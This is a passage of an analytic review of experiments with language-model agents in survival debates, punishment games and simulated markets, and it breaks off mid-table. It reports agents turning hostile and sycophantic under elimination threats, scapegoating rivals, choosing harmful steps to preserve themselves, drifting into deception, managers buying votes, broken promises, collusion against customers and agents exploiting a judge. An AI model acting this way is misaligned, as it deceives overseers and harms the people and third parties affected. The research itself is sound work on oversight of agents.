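In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and write new ones over several rounds. Ma and colleagues compared ordinary debates with survival debates, in which they told each debater that it was in a zero-sum game with one winner. A debater could win only if "the Evaluator" adopted its proposal, and the loser would receive nothing and face removal from the platform. The instructions made the task the first priority and did not tell any debater to attack a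 rival.

In each round, all debaters read everything from earlier rounds, then wrote their proposals at the same time. They had neutral names such as "Agent A" and no assigned personalities. The smaller group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The larger group added GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT-4o, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. These ten models were the top ten in August 2025 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

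The groups worked on three kinds of task. For BrowseComp-Plus, the debaters answered factual questions that take a long search and have one right answer. For Researchy Questions, they developed a research proposal on an open question. For the persuasion task, they wrote a short essay defending an assigned position on a social issue.

Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for aggressiveness, puffery, incendiary tone and sycophancy. The over-competition score is the average of the four ratings, so an answer with the highest aggressiveness rating and zeros on the rest scores only 1. The rating instructions define aggressiveness more broadly than the paper's main text does, counting the treatment of opponents' ideas as "incomplete or inferior". In one example of aggressiveness, a debater dismisses its rivals' privacy plans as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric",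 which attacks the plans more than the debaters who proposed them. A lower rating may therefore partly mean that debaters compared themselves with rivals less often.

The fair judge took no part in the debate. After each round it scored the proposals and added a line of advice, which all debaters could read. It scored essays and research proposals on comprehensiveness, detail, feasibility and novelty, and factual answers on accuracy, completeness, clarity and confidence. The judge did not assess the debaters' conduct and could not punish them. Ma and colleagues also told it to name only drawbacks, without compliments.

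Ma and colleagues also tried a biased judge, which favoured one debater by name, and peer voting, in which the debaters themselves chose the worst proposal.

### How much of the rise the judge removed

The table shows over-competition in the groups of four. The last column gives the drop after the judge was added as a share of the rise caused by the survival instructions.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Survival debate | Survival debate with fair judge | Share of the rise removed |
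|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 67% |
| Persuasion | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 52% |

The 92% figure for factual search means little because the rise was only 0.12 on a scale that goes up to 4, so rounding alone could noticeably change the percentage. On the other two tasks, the judge removed between half and two thirds of a much larger rise.

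The judge also lowered the separate ratings for aggressiveness:

| Task | Ordinary debate | Survival debate | Survival debate with fair judge | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 83% |
| Research questions | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 | 92% |
| Persuasion | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 | 53% |

With a fair judge, aggressiveness almost disappeared on research questions, but puffery fell only from 2.62 to 1.76, still more than twice its level in ordinary debate. The pooled score therefore understates how much the judge reduced attacks on rivals on research questions. On the persuasion task, the judge removed about half of the rise in each of aggressiveness, puffery and incendiary tone.

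Ma and colleagues did not run an ordinary debate with ten models, so the larger groups only allow a comparison of survival debates with and without the judge. With the judge, over-competition fell from 0.11 to 0.03 on factual search, from 0.89 to 0.55 on research questions and from 0.92 to 0.61 on persuasion. Aggressiveness on the same tasks fell from 0.16 to 0.03, from 0.90 to 0.23 and from 0.96 to 0.54. Even without a judge, the larger groups were less competitive than the smaller ones, but group size may not be the reason, because four of the six added models, including GPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o, were more restrained than the rest.

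The tables give no sample sizes or margins of error. The win rates that Ma and colleagues report for peer voting are consistent with 75 debates on persuasion and 63 on research questions. If the main experiments were about as large, chance is unlikely to explain the fall in aggressiveness from 1.59 to 0.18, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. The averages may also understate the judge's effect, because the debaters wrote their first proposals before the judge had commented.

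### Attention to the task

Ma and colleagues think that the judge worked by drawing the debaters' attention back to the task. They write a debater's reward as

reward = λ₁ × (success at the task) + λ₂ × (success against rivals)

and suggest that the judge's comments changed the balance between the two weights. They did not estimate the weights, so the formula only restates their explanation. Their measures of task performance offer a better test. In the table, each cell gives the result for ordinary debate, survival debate and survival debate with the fair judge, in that order. A dash marks the missing ordinary debates.

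| Task and group size | Accuracy or factuality | Topic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Factual search, 4 | 0.24, 0.20, 0.10 | 14.7%, 30.0%, 0% |
| Factual search, 10 | –, 0.23, 0.10 | –, 58.0%, 5.0% |
| Research questions, 4 | 0.28, 0.10, 0.21 | 25.4%, 17.5%, 5.4% |
| Research questions, 10 | –, 0.08, 0.12 | –, 38.1%, 20.0% |
| Persuasion, 4 | 0.50, 0.26, 0.36 | 14.7%, 80.7%, 9.1% |
| Persuasion, 10 | –, 0.36, 0.40 | –, 68.0%, 22.1% |

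Accuracy, used for factual search, is the share of responses that contain the correct answer. Factuality, used for the other tasks, is the average truth score of the claims in an answer. A language model checked each claim against web searches and gave half credit to partly true ones. Topic shift is meant to measure how often answers drift away from the question over the rounds. It is the share of cases in which the similarity between answer and topic changed significantly, but the published formula also counts answers that moved closer to the topic.

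Many of these results fit the explanation. With the judge, topic shift fell and factuality rose in all four comparisons. On persuasion, groups of four regained 0.10 of the 0.24 they had lost in factuality.

But attention to the task cannot be the whole explanation, because debaters can evidently stay on topic and still belittle each other. On research questions, the survival instructions raised aggressiveness from 0.06 to 1.59 while topic shift fell. On persuasion, the judge brought topic shift below its level in ordinary debate, but aggressiveness stayed more than four times as high as in ordinary debate.

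Ma and colleagues also suggest that over-competition was higher on the open-ended tasks because debaters had no right answer to converge on. This is plausible, but these tasks also called for longer, more rhetorical writing, which gave debaters more opportunity to boast or sound alarmed. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

### Fewer right answers

The fair judge lowered accuracy on factual search from 0.20 to 0.10 in groups of four and from 0.23 to 0.10 in groups of ten. The judge would have looked successful to anyone who measured only the debaters' manners.

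Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculation that a hard search requires. They do not report how similar the debaters' answers became, so this explanation is a guess. Convergence could do such damage, however. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a broad evaluation of multi-agent debate, found that further rounds brought little improvement, partly because a misleading consensus can overturn valid arguments.

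Other researchers expect a judge to have the opposite effect. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) includes an independent adjudicator because debaters tend to agree too early without one. That adjudicator rules on each challenge and rebuttal without knowing the debaters' personas and offers no arguments of its own. The fair judge in the Hunger Game Debate instead advised all the debaters on what to write next, which could well have pushed them towards the same answer.

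The judge may also have misled the debaters, because its published instructions contained neither the right answer nor any documents to check. It had to rate accuracy largely by how convincing an answer looked, and it gave marks for confidence. A debater with a tentative but correct answer could have scored lower than one who was confidently wrong.

A third party can moderate a debate without making it less accurate. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a moderator to decide when a debate should stop and which answer to accept. Across five benchmarks, the moderator was generally more accurate than voting or an untrained model judge, though the untrained judge was competitive on one set of mathematics problems. The debates involved no survival threat, and the study measured accuracy but not hostility. It remains unclear whether one judge could both improve accuracy and reduce hostility.

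### A judge with a favourite

The biased judge is the best available check on whether fairness mattered, but Ma and colleagues report its effects only for persuasion. They told it to believe that one debater's proposals were consistently the most promising, to praise that debater warmly, and to avoid specific suggestions for improvement.

This judge did not reduce over-competition and made the debaters much more sycophantic, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. It also slightly increased puffery in o3 and Grok 4. Aggressiveness and incendiary tone still fell, so a judge may not need to be fair if the aim is only to stop debaters from insulting each other.

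The flattery suggests another explanation for the fair judge's effect. The debaters knew that an Evaluator would choose the winner, and they may have mistaken the judge for the Evaluator or treated it as a guide to what the Evaluator wanted. They could then have been competing as hard as before, but now to win the judge's approval. This would explain why puffery remained high under a fair judge that gave marks for novelty and comprehensiveness. If this is right, debaters might ignore a judge they knew had no influence on the outcome.

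However, the two judges differed in more than fairness, because the biased judge gave no scores and had no criteria for assessing the work. A cleaner experiment would keep the fair judge's comments and scores but assign them to the wrong debaters. Another would replace the judge with a fixed reminder of the task after each round. If the reminder reduced aggressiveness just as much, neither the judgment nor its fairness would be necessary.

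*The Social Laboratory* (2025) offers some evidence that a third party's approach matters. Debates between two contrarian agents had better outcomes with a moderator who tried to build consensus than with a neutral one. The agents' scores on psychological questionnaires hardly changed, so the moderator seems to have affected the conversation but not the agents' dispositions. A judge's effect might likewise end once it stops commenting.

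### Voting by rivals

In peer voting, which needs no outsider, each debater named the worst proposal, and the group learned the result of the majority vote. In one version, the debater with the most votes had to leave. The four ratings for that version average to an over-competition score of 0.59 on research questions and 0.70 on persuasion, nearly the same as with the fair judge.

This fall may be partly due to which models remained in the debate. Claude Opus 4 became the most incendiary of the four models under the survival instructions and was usually the first to leave. On research questions it lasted exactly one round on average, so the later averages would have excluded its answers.

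Some of the hostility also moved into the reasons debaters gave for their votes. These had aggressiveness ratings between 1.33 and 1.85, compared with 0.69 for proposals on persuasion and 0.31 for proposals on research questions. The two kinds of text are not strictly comparable, because asking debaters to name the worst proposal invites criticism. Still, rating only the proposals would miss this hostility.

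Voting also became more strategic. Ma and colleagues looked for scapegoating, or voting against someone to protect oneself. On the 0–4 scale, it rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on persuasion, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research questions. Open statements of a wish to win rose more, from 0.05 to 0.80 on persuasion and from 0.09 to 0.97 on research questions. Some of this increase results from the game's design, because normally only two debaters remained by the third round, so each had one rival to vote against.

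Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that votes mainly reflected quality, because the models' success roughly matched their positions on LMArena. Four models are too few to establish this, and the match was imperfect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena but won fewer debates than o3 on both tasks. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) provides better evidence because it had 12 agents assess one another's answers. Their scores closely tracked accuracy on two public benchmarks, but also depended on whether agents could see who had written an answer and on where the answer appeared. Peer scores can therefore be informative without being impartial, and the threat of elimination gives voters a further reason to be unfair.

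### How real was the pressure?

Apart from the peer votes, the threat of elimination existed only in the instructions. The instructions combined a zero-sum contest, a single winner, an Evaluator and removal from the platform, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the debaters hostile. The models may also have been imitating the style of a familiar kind of story.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) shows how easily instructions can change the tone of a debate. Committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 opinion questions. When Qian told them to be friendly, 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the committee, reported strong agreement with the previous speaker. When Qian told them to stress-test each other's positions, the share fell to 10% to 19%. The models' answers to the original question stayed the same from beginning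 to end in over 90% of comparisons. Polite or hostile wording may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will decide. Unlike Qian, Ma and colleagues did not ask for hostility, so their debaters' aggression is at least partly the models' own response to the stakes.

The debaters' opinions of their own conduct are even less reliable. After the debates, Ma and colleagues told each model that it had won, and separately that it had lost, regardless of the result, and asked it to reflect. In the groups of four, models told they had lost accepted their punishment in at least 98% of cases. In the group of ten, the same four models accepted it in at most 8% of cases and usually named another debater as more deserving. Ma and colleagues do not explain this reversal. They also used such answers to calculate a kindness score, on which more competitive models tended to score lower. This score deserves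 little weight because the answers changed so much between the groups.

Threats in a prompt can affect a model's choices as well as its language. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model managed a company's financial files and faced dismissal if the company kept losing money. Most of the models tested chose risky or harmful steps to preserve themselves, at least in their private reasoning. But each agent worked alone, so this was not aggression between rivals.

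### Similar experiments with newer models

No study appears to have repeated the fair-judge experiment with models released in 2026. Several newer studies examine competition among agents without a judge, and their findings differ on how much aggression competition causes.

In *The Energy Society* (2026), by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, five small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B, spent energy on every word they generated and earned it back by answering exam questions. An agent with no energy stopped acting unless another agent donated some. In one version, agents could also sabotage each other using little energy, but they rarely did so, even when told to maximize their own energy. When competing, they sometimes gave others self-serving advice. A rating of hostile language would probably miss this subtler form of harm.

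The contrast with the Hunger Game Debate could come from the models, the rules, or both. In the Energy Society, agents can survive without removing one another and can do well by choosing different jobs, whereas Ma and colleagues allowed only one winner in their debate. A designer who can avoid a contest with only one winner may have less need for a judge.

Models also respond differently to the same competition. In the *MemeEconomy* (2026) tournament, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4 won while behaving safely, whereas other models overrode ethical concerns under economic pressure. In the Hunger Game Debate, GPT-5 was among the more restrained debaters, although it ranked second on LMArena. A judge's average effect on one group of models may therefore not hold for another.

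Competition may become more harmful when agents learn from it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) let six language-model agents revise their strategies across 50 competitive scenarios and found that they settled on deception, which they increasingly justified or denied. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), where pairs of models tried to convince each other, toxic debaters won significantly more often than civil ones and needed fewer rounds. In terms of the deterrence condition, these debaters gained by attacking, and a judge that only comments imposes no fine to offset that gain. Such a judge can help only if civil arguments win more often after it comments.

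### When the verdict decides who stays

The fair judge's scores had no stated effect on who won. If the scores did affect who won, agents might take the judge more seriously, but they would also have a reason to manipulate the result.

Ranking agents against each other can reward sabotage. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents gathered resources for team projects, and every ten turns an overseer removed the one that had contributed least. The overseer applied this rule to everyone without error, but an agent could survive either by increasing its own contribution or by reducing a rival's. A judge avoids this problem if it removes only agents that fall below a fixed standard, or if it also penalizes sabotage.

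The other danger is that agents learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on debate games whose rules should, in theory, reward honest argument. The agents instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator that assessed their arguments, or settled into debates that conveyed no information. The models in the Hunger Game Debate had no such training and saw their judge for only a few rounds, so they had little chance to discover its weaknesses.

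## Punishment among language-model agents in cooperation games

Agents can ignore a judge that only comments. In other experiments, language-model agents can take points away from each other. These experiments measure how much agents contribute to a common pot or how sparingly they use a shared resource, not how hostile they are, and the punisher is usually another player.

### Peers who can choose to live under sanctions

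In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play a 15-round public goods game, adapted from the experiment in which people gradually moved to a community with sanctions. Each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and one without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among members. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

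Agents punished their peers and could not talk to one another. Each agent received a new label every round, so none could build a reputation or pursue a grudge against a particular agent.

Deterring a free rider took few tokens if most members helped. In a sanctioning group of seven, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its own. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18.

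The table gives averages for each model. Free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Time in sanctioning group | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
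| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The first four models answer without first reasoning privately at length, and none of them free-rode. Llama contributed about as much as people did in the original experiment. The other models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini mostly avoided the sanctioning group, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. o1-preview switched between contributing and free riding. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini largely contributed a fixed amount of around 10 tokens.

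Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for each reward. This preference saved the groups a lot of tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, counting the punisher's own. Without punishment, agents would earn an average of 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, earned almost exactly that. The same formula gives 47.5 tokens a round for o3-mini at high effort, but its agents earned only 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

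The threat of punishment probably did not make Llama cooperate, judging by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' further tests. Llama contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment took only 1 token from the target, and 18.5 when punishing cost the punisher 3 tokens instead of 1. The results suggest that Llama would have contributed almost everything anyway, though these were single runs and no version removed sanctions altogether. In the same tests, o1-mini kept free-riding, contributing 6.1 and 3.3 tokens respectively.

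Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. They had GPT-4o classify the agents' stated reasons for their contributions, and it identified free riding in 28.3% of cases for the defecting agents and 0.1% for the cooperative ones. But o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so their shared training could explain part of the difference. The experiments ran from January to March 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

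### Peers whose fines lowered contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, directly compared games with and without punishment. Groups of four agents played the ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people, again with 20 tokens each per round. In the punishment games, each agent could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a model.

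The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means agents punished generous members more heavily.

| Model size | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
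| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

When they could punish each other, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the last round, but models of every size contributed slightly less. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished generous members more, much like the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities. Only the 32B model leaned towards punishing low contributors.

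Retaliation does not seem to explain the antisocial pattern. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next stayed within 0.13 of zero. The 1.5B and 14B models already punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo suggests that these models reflexively picked out the most conspicuous contributor. That explanation does not fit the 7B model, which punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the game as a whole.

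With the 32B model, contributions did not rise even though the fines may have been large enough on average to make free riding unprofitable. If the model's figure of −0.25 counts punishment points, each token an agent kept back attracted an extra 0.25 points, which took away 0.75 tokens, more than the 0.6 the agent gained by keeping it.

The instructions may explain this. Teo's published prompts for the contribution decision don't mention that others can punish, and the sample history lists contributions and earnings but no fines. If agents in the punishment games saw the same text, they could notice a fine only as an unexplained drop in earnings. The games would then be a poor test of whether the threat of punishment deters language models. The absence of retaliation would also be unsurprising, because agents can't retaliate for a fine they don't know about.

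Teo offers another explanation, based on level-k theory. A level-0 player ignores the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. On this account, a model retrieves a level that its training associates with a type of game and keeps it throughout. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the game without punishment, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. The 32B model usually kept contributing even when the prompt announced the final round. An agent that does not adjust during a game would not learn from being fined. But the 32B model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token that the others contributed according to the prompt, so a sanction described in advance might still work.

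### Parsing errors and the word "punishment"

Some punishment may have gone unrecorded because of a software error. Agents gave their punishment decisions as free text, and the program recorded a zero when it could not find a number. Teo therefore treats the recorded total as a minimum, but argues that the errors hardly affect the targeting and retaliation figures. That is too optimistic if the errors were common, because zeros scattered at random would weaken both patterns. Retaliation could therefore have been stronger than measured.

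Teo also checked whether agents were reacting to the word "punishment" by describing the same sanction in four ways. These were the last-round contributions:

| Name of the sanction | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Punishment" | 11.1 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| "Deduction" | 10.8 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| "Fee" | 9.8 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| "Points" | 9.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

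The harshest word did not consistently lower contributions, so Teo attributes the fall to the cost of the sanctions. But the 14B model's contributions varied by 4.8 tokens between labels, more than twice the drop that followed when punishment became available. The 7B model contributed more under the label "fees" than without any punishment. Without margins of error, it is hard to tell whether wording or chance caused these differences. Either way, a fall of about 2 tokens under one label is weak evidence that punishment harms cooperation.

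### A fishery policed by its users

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a simulated fishery and tested it first with ten rule-based agents, which followed simple formulas instead of a language model. Every agent had to eat a fixed amount of fish each round and starved if its savings ran out. Agents sometimes inspected their peers and could fine any who had caught more than the group's norm allowed. Under the listed parameters, agents lost nothing by punishing, so they had no reason to leave it to others.

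When punishment was switched off after 15 rounds, cooperation fell and the fish ran out faster. This follows fairly directly from the simulation's rules. Agents copied the strategies of those who earned more, and fines made overfishing less profitable, so it was less likely to spread. Language models don't copy strategies by formula, so the result can't be applied to them without further testing.

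Gupta and colleagues then ran the fishery with language models, but their agents could always punish, so there was no comparison with a game without punishment. Each agent read the group's policy and some information about other villagers, then chose one villager or nobody to punish. Agents also proposed policies and voted on them. Each began with either an altruistic motto, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one.

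Runs lasted at most 50 rounds. Where fish bred quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually collapsed after about 30. Where fish bred slowly, these larger models lasted longer if they began with altruistic mottos, and smaller models collapsed early whatever their motto. A run counted as collapsed when a single agent starved, so groups could fail by fishing too little as well as too much. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its fishing as conditions changed, and by round 50 it had proposed a policy of strict limits with penalties.

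When Gupta and colleagues removed both the vote and information about more successful peers, groups survived an average of 16.2 rounds, compared with 21.0 overall. Groups of agents that began selfish and had only the vote survived an average of 38.2 rounds. Shared rules seem to have helped these agents, but it is unclear whether punishment added anything.

### Talk and lessons before a punishment game

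Agents that agree on a rule still have to enforce it without wasting their gains. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested groups of four agents, one each from Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The agents played ten rounds of a public goods game with peer punishment, in which an agent could again spend 1 token to take 3 from another. In some games, each agent could also broadcast one word before deciding.

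| Growth of the pot | Could agents talk? | Share contributed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 times | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 times | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 times | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the smaller multiplier, talking raised contributions but made everyone poorer. Without punishment, ten rounds at a 71% contribution rate would have earned each agent about 285 tokens, but punishment destroyed more than half of that. Groups that could not talk lost about 73 tokens to punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents that signalled cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Alsobay and colleagues found that talking made peer punishment work better for people, so the effect of communication may not carry over to language models.

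The better results with the larger multiplier are weak evidence of how agents behave in a social dilemma. When the pot is multiplied by four and split among four agents, each contributed token returns exactly one token to its contributor, so free riding gains nothing. The agents only had to notice that contributing lost them nothing and helped the others. The earnings are also puzzling, because ten rounds of full contribution without punishment should yield 800 tokens, not 480.

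Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to prepare agents for the punishment game by having them play simpler games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson, which went into the agents' instructions for the next game. In the punishment game, agents without this preparation earned 211.7 tokens, those that had played one related game earned 199.0, and those that had played the full series earned 153.6.

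The lessons seem to have caused the damage. Agents that played the full series but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. The early games were very short, so defecting was often profitable, and the lessons included advice to defect. One agent cited these lessons to justify defecting from the first round of the longer game, even though its rivals could now punish it. Another used its lessons to justify fining a member that had contributed 10 tokens when the others had given between 12 and 15. A judge that learns from summaries of past cases could likewise adopt a rule that suited those cases and apply it where it does harm.

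None of this measures the effect of punishment itself, because Madmoun and Lahlou never ran the final game without it. Their figures also vary noticeably. Two groups of trials with apparently identical settings, both without talk or preparation, averaged 211.7 and 184.4 tokens.

### Managers who can punish

When one agent does all the punishing, agents no longer need to agree on who should punish whom. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave this power to a manager in groups of five. All five agents received 20 tokens a round and contributed to a pot that was multiplied by 1.6. Only the manager could see what each agent had contributed. It could spend up to 10 tokens on punishing and up to 10 on rewarding. Each token spent on punishing took 3 from the target, and each token spent on rewarding gave the target 3. The manager had more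 power than its peers but, unlike an outsider, had its own earnings to protect.

A worker that keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6, and a manager can cancel this gain by spending 5 tokens on punishment. The manager's budget is enough to deter two free riders at a time. If all four workers free-ride, the manager can take only 7.5 tokens from each, so free riding stays profitable unless rewards make up the difference.

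Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in June 2026, with five trials of 20 rounds for each setting. They counted an agent as cooperating in any round where it contributed any tokens. By this measure, Claude cooperated in every round without a manager, although it contributed only half its tokens.

Their most striking claim is that Grok became fully cooperative once a manager could punish it, with cooperation rising from 16% to 100%. But the groups with a manager could also talk, while those in the 16% condition could not. A third condition separates the two changes:

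| Model | No talk, no manager | Talk, no manager | Talk and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Nearly all of Grok's improvement came from talking. Qwen's results with a manager depended on how the group chose one. Cooperation was highest under a permanent manager and lowest when the role rotated, when it was slightly lower than in groups that could only talk.

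Mixed groups test the manager's effect better, because their agents could talk with or without one. Seyedin and colleagues formed six groups, each leaving out one of the six models. With an elected manager, all six groups cooperated 99–100% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five groups that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the group that left it out. In groups with Qwen and Grok, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. However, four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating 99.5% of the time without a manager.

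This is the best evidence among these experiments that giving someone the power to punish helps language models cooperate, but not conclusive evidence. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one set of trials and 55.5% in another, although neither set had a manager or allowed talk. Differences of 9 to 19.5 points could therefore be partly due to chance, even though all five groups changed in the same direction. The managers could also reward, and none of the twelve experiments tested the two powers separately. Elections also gave managers a reason to campaign on their record, which may itself have encouraged cooperation.

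The manager's model affected how much some workers gave. Claude workers always cooperated under a Qwen manager, but they gave 10 of their 20 tokens each, compared with almost all 20 under a Claude or Grok manager. Whether workers cooperated at all seems to depend more on their own model, as Seyedin and colleagues emphasize. Qwen workers cooperated 91–95% of the time under a permanent manager running on Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. All-Qwen groups cooperated 56–76% of the time in one experiment but 88.5–96.5% in another, where they elected the manager and the instructions added a line about who the other players were. Managers from other model families may therefore have made no difference to Qwen workers.

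A manager who wants to keep the job can also misuse the job's powers. Candidates could send private messages before elections, and some offered rewards for votes. Only Claude and Qwen did this when the job was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did when it paid 5 tokens a round. In single-model groups, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Agents kept only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace, so bribery was unreliable. But a manager who offers rewards for votes is no longer judging agents only by their contributions.

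Managers also had little effect on Qwen's honesty. It still broke about 21% of its promises about contributions when everyone could see who had been punished, and about as many when punishment was anonymous. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none when punishment was public and 2.0–4.3% when it was anonymous. These differences are small, and Seyedin and colleagues give no margins of error, so they only weakly support publishing a judge's decisions.

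### An outside enforcer in a market

A manager or a peer has a stake in the game, and sometimes all the players gain from the offence. *Institutional AI* (2026) examines such a case. Language-model agents run competing firms and can collude by dividing a market between them, which harms customers, who are not players in the game.

The market follows the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms can each sell two products, production costs nothing, and the price of each product is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If both firms compete in both products, each firm sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32. If they divide the market so that each sells a different product, each sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm 4 more, while customers pay 50%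 more per unit.

The firms now face their own social dilemma, because either could earn 9 more by quietly selling 3 units of the other's product. If they could fine each other, they might punish this competition and make their collusion more stable. Peer punishment would then help the firms at the customers' expense, which is a strong reason to give an outsider the power to punish.

*Institutional AI* compares three arrangements:

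1. Ungoverned: the agents run their firms without any rule against collusion.
2. Constitutional: the agents' instructions prohibit collusion, but nobody enforces the prohibition.
3. Institutional: a system outside the market enforces published rules while the agents trade.

The third arrangement resembles the electronic institutions of earlier multi-agent systems. Its rules are a public document that software can carry out, built around what the paper calls a governance graph. The system also adds entries to a log, and nobody can remove them. Cryptographic digests, short codes computed from a file's contents, show whether anyone has altered the rules or the log. A firm that disputes a sanction could therefore check which rule applied and what the system had recorded.

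*Institutional AI* measures collusion by how far each firm specializes and how concentrated the market for each product is. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example above, this is 0.5 for each product when the firms compete equally and 1 when they divide the market. Specialization is how much a firm's output varies across products, divided by its average output. It is 0 when the firm sells equal amounts of both products and 1 when it sells only one. The paper compares such measures with the values expected under competition and sorts the outcomes into tiers of collusion.

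Enforcement reduced market division compared with both other arrangements. The comparison with the unenforced prohibition is more informative, because agents in both cases had a rule against collusion. It suggests that the consequences mattered, not just knowing the rule. This fits the deterrence condition, because a written prohibition alone imposes no fine to offset the gain from colluding.

The enforcer still has to tell collusion from ordinary specialization. A firm that can make one product more cheaply than its rival might sell only that product without any agreement. An enforcer that looked only at market shares could fine it for being efficient, and colluding firms could avoid a fine by selling a few units of each other's products. Evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the agents, would make both mistakes less likely.

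### Size, wording or the punisher?

The results conflict partly because the experiments compare different things. Only some of them changed whether anyone could punish:

| Experiment | Punisher | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Peer | Weaker or costlier punishment | Llama's contributions barely changed |
| Teo | Peer | With and without punishment | Contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens |
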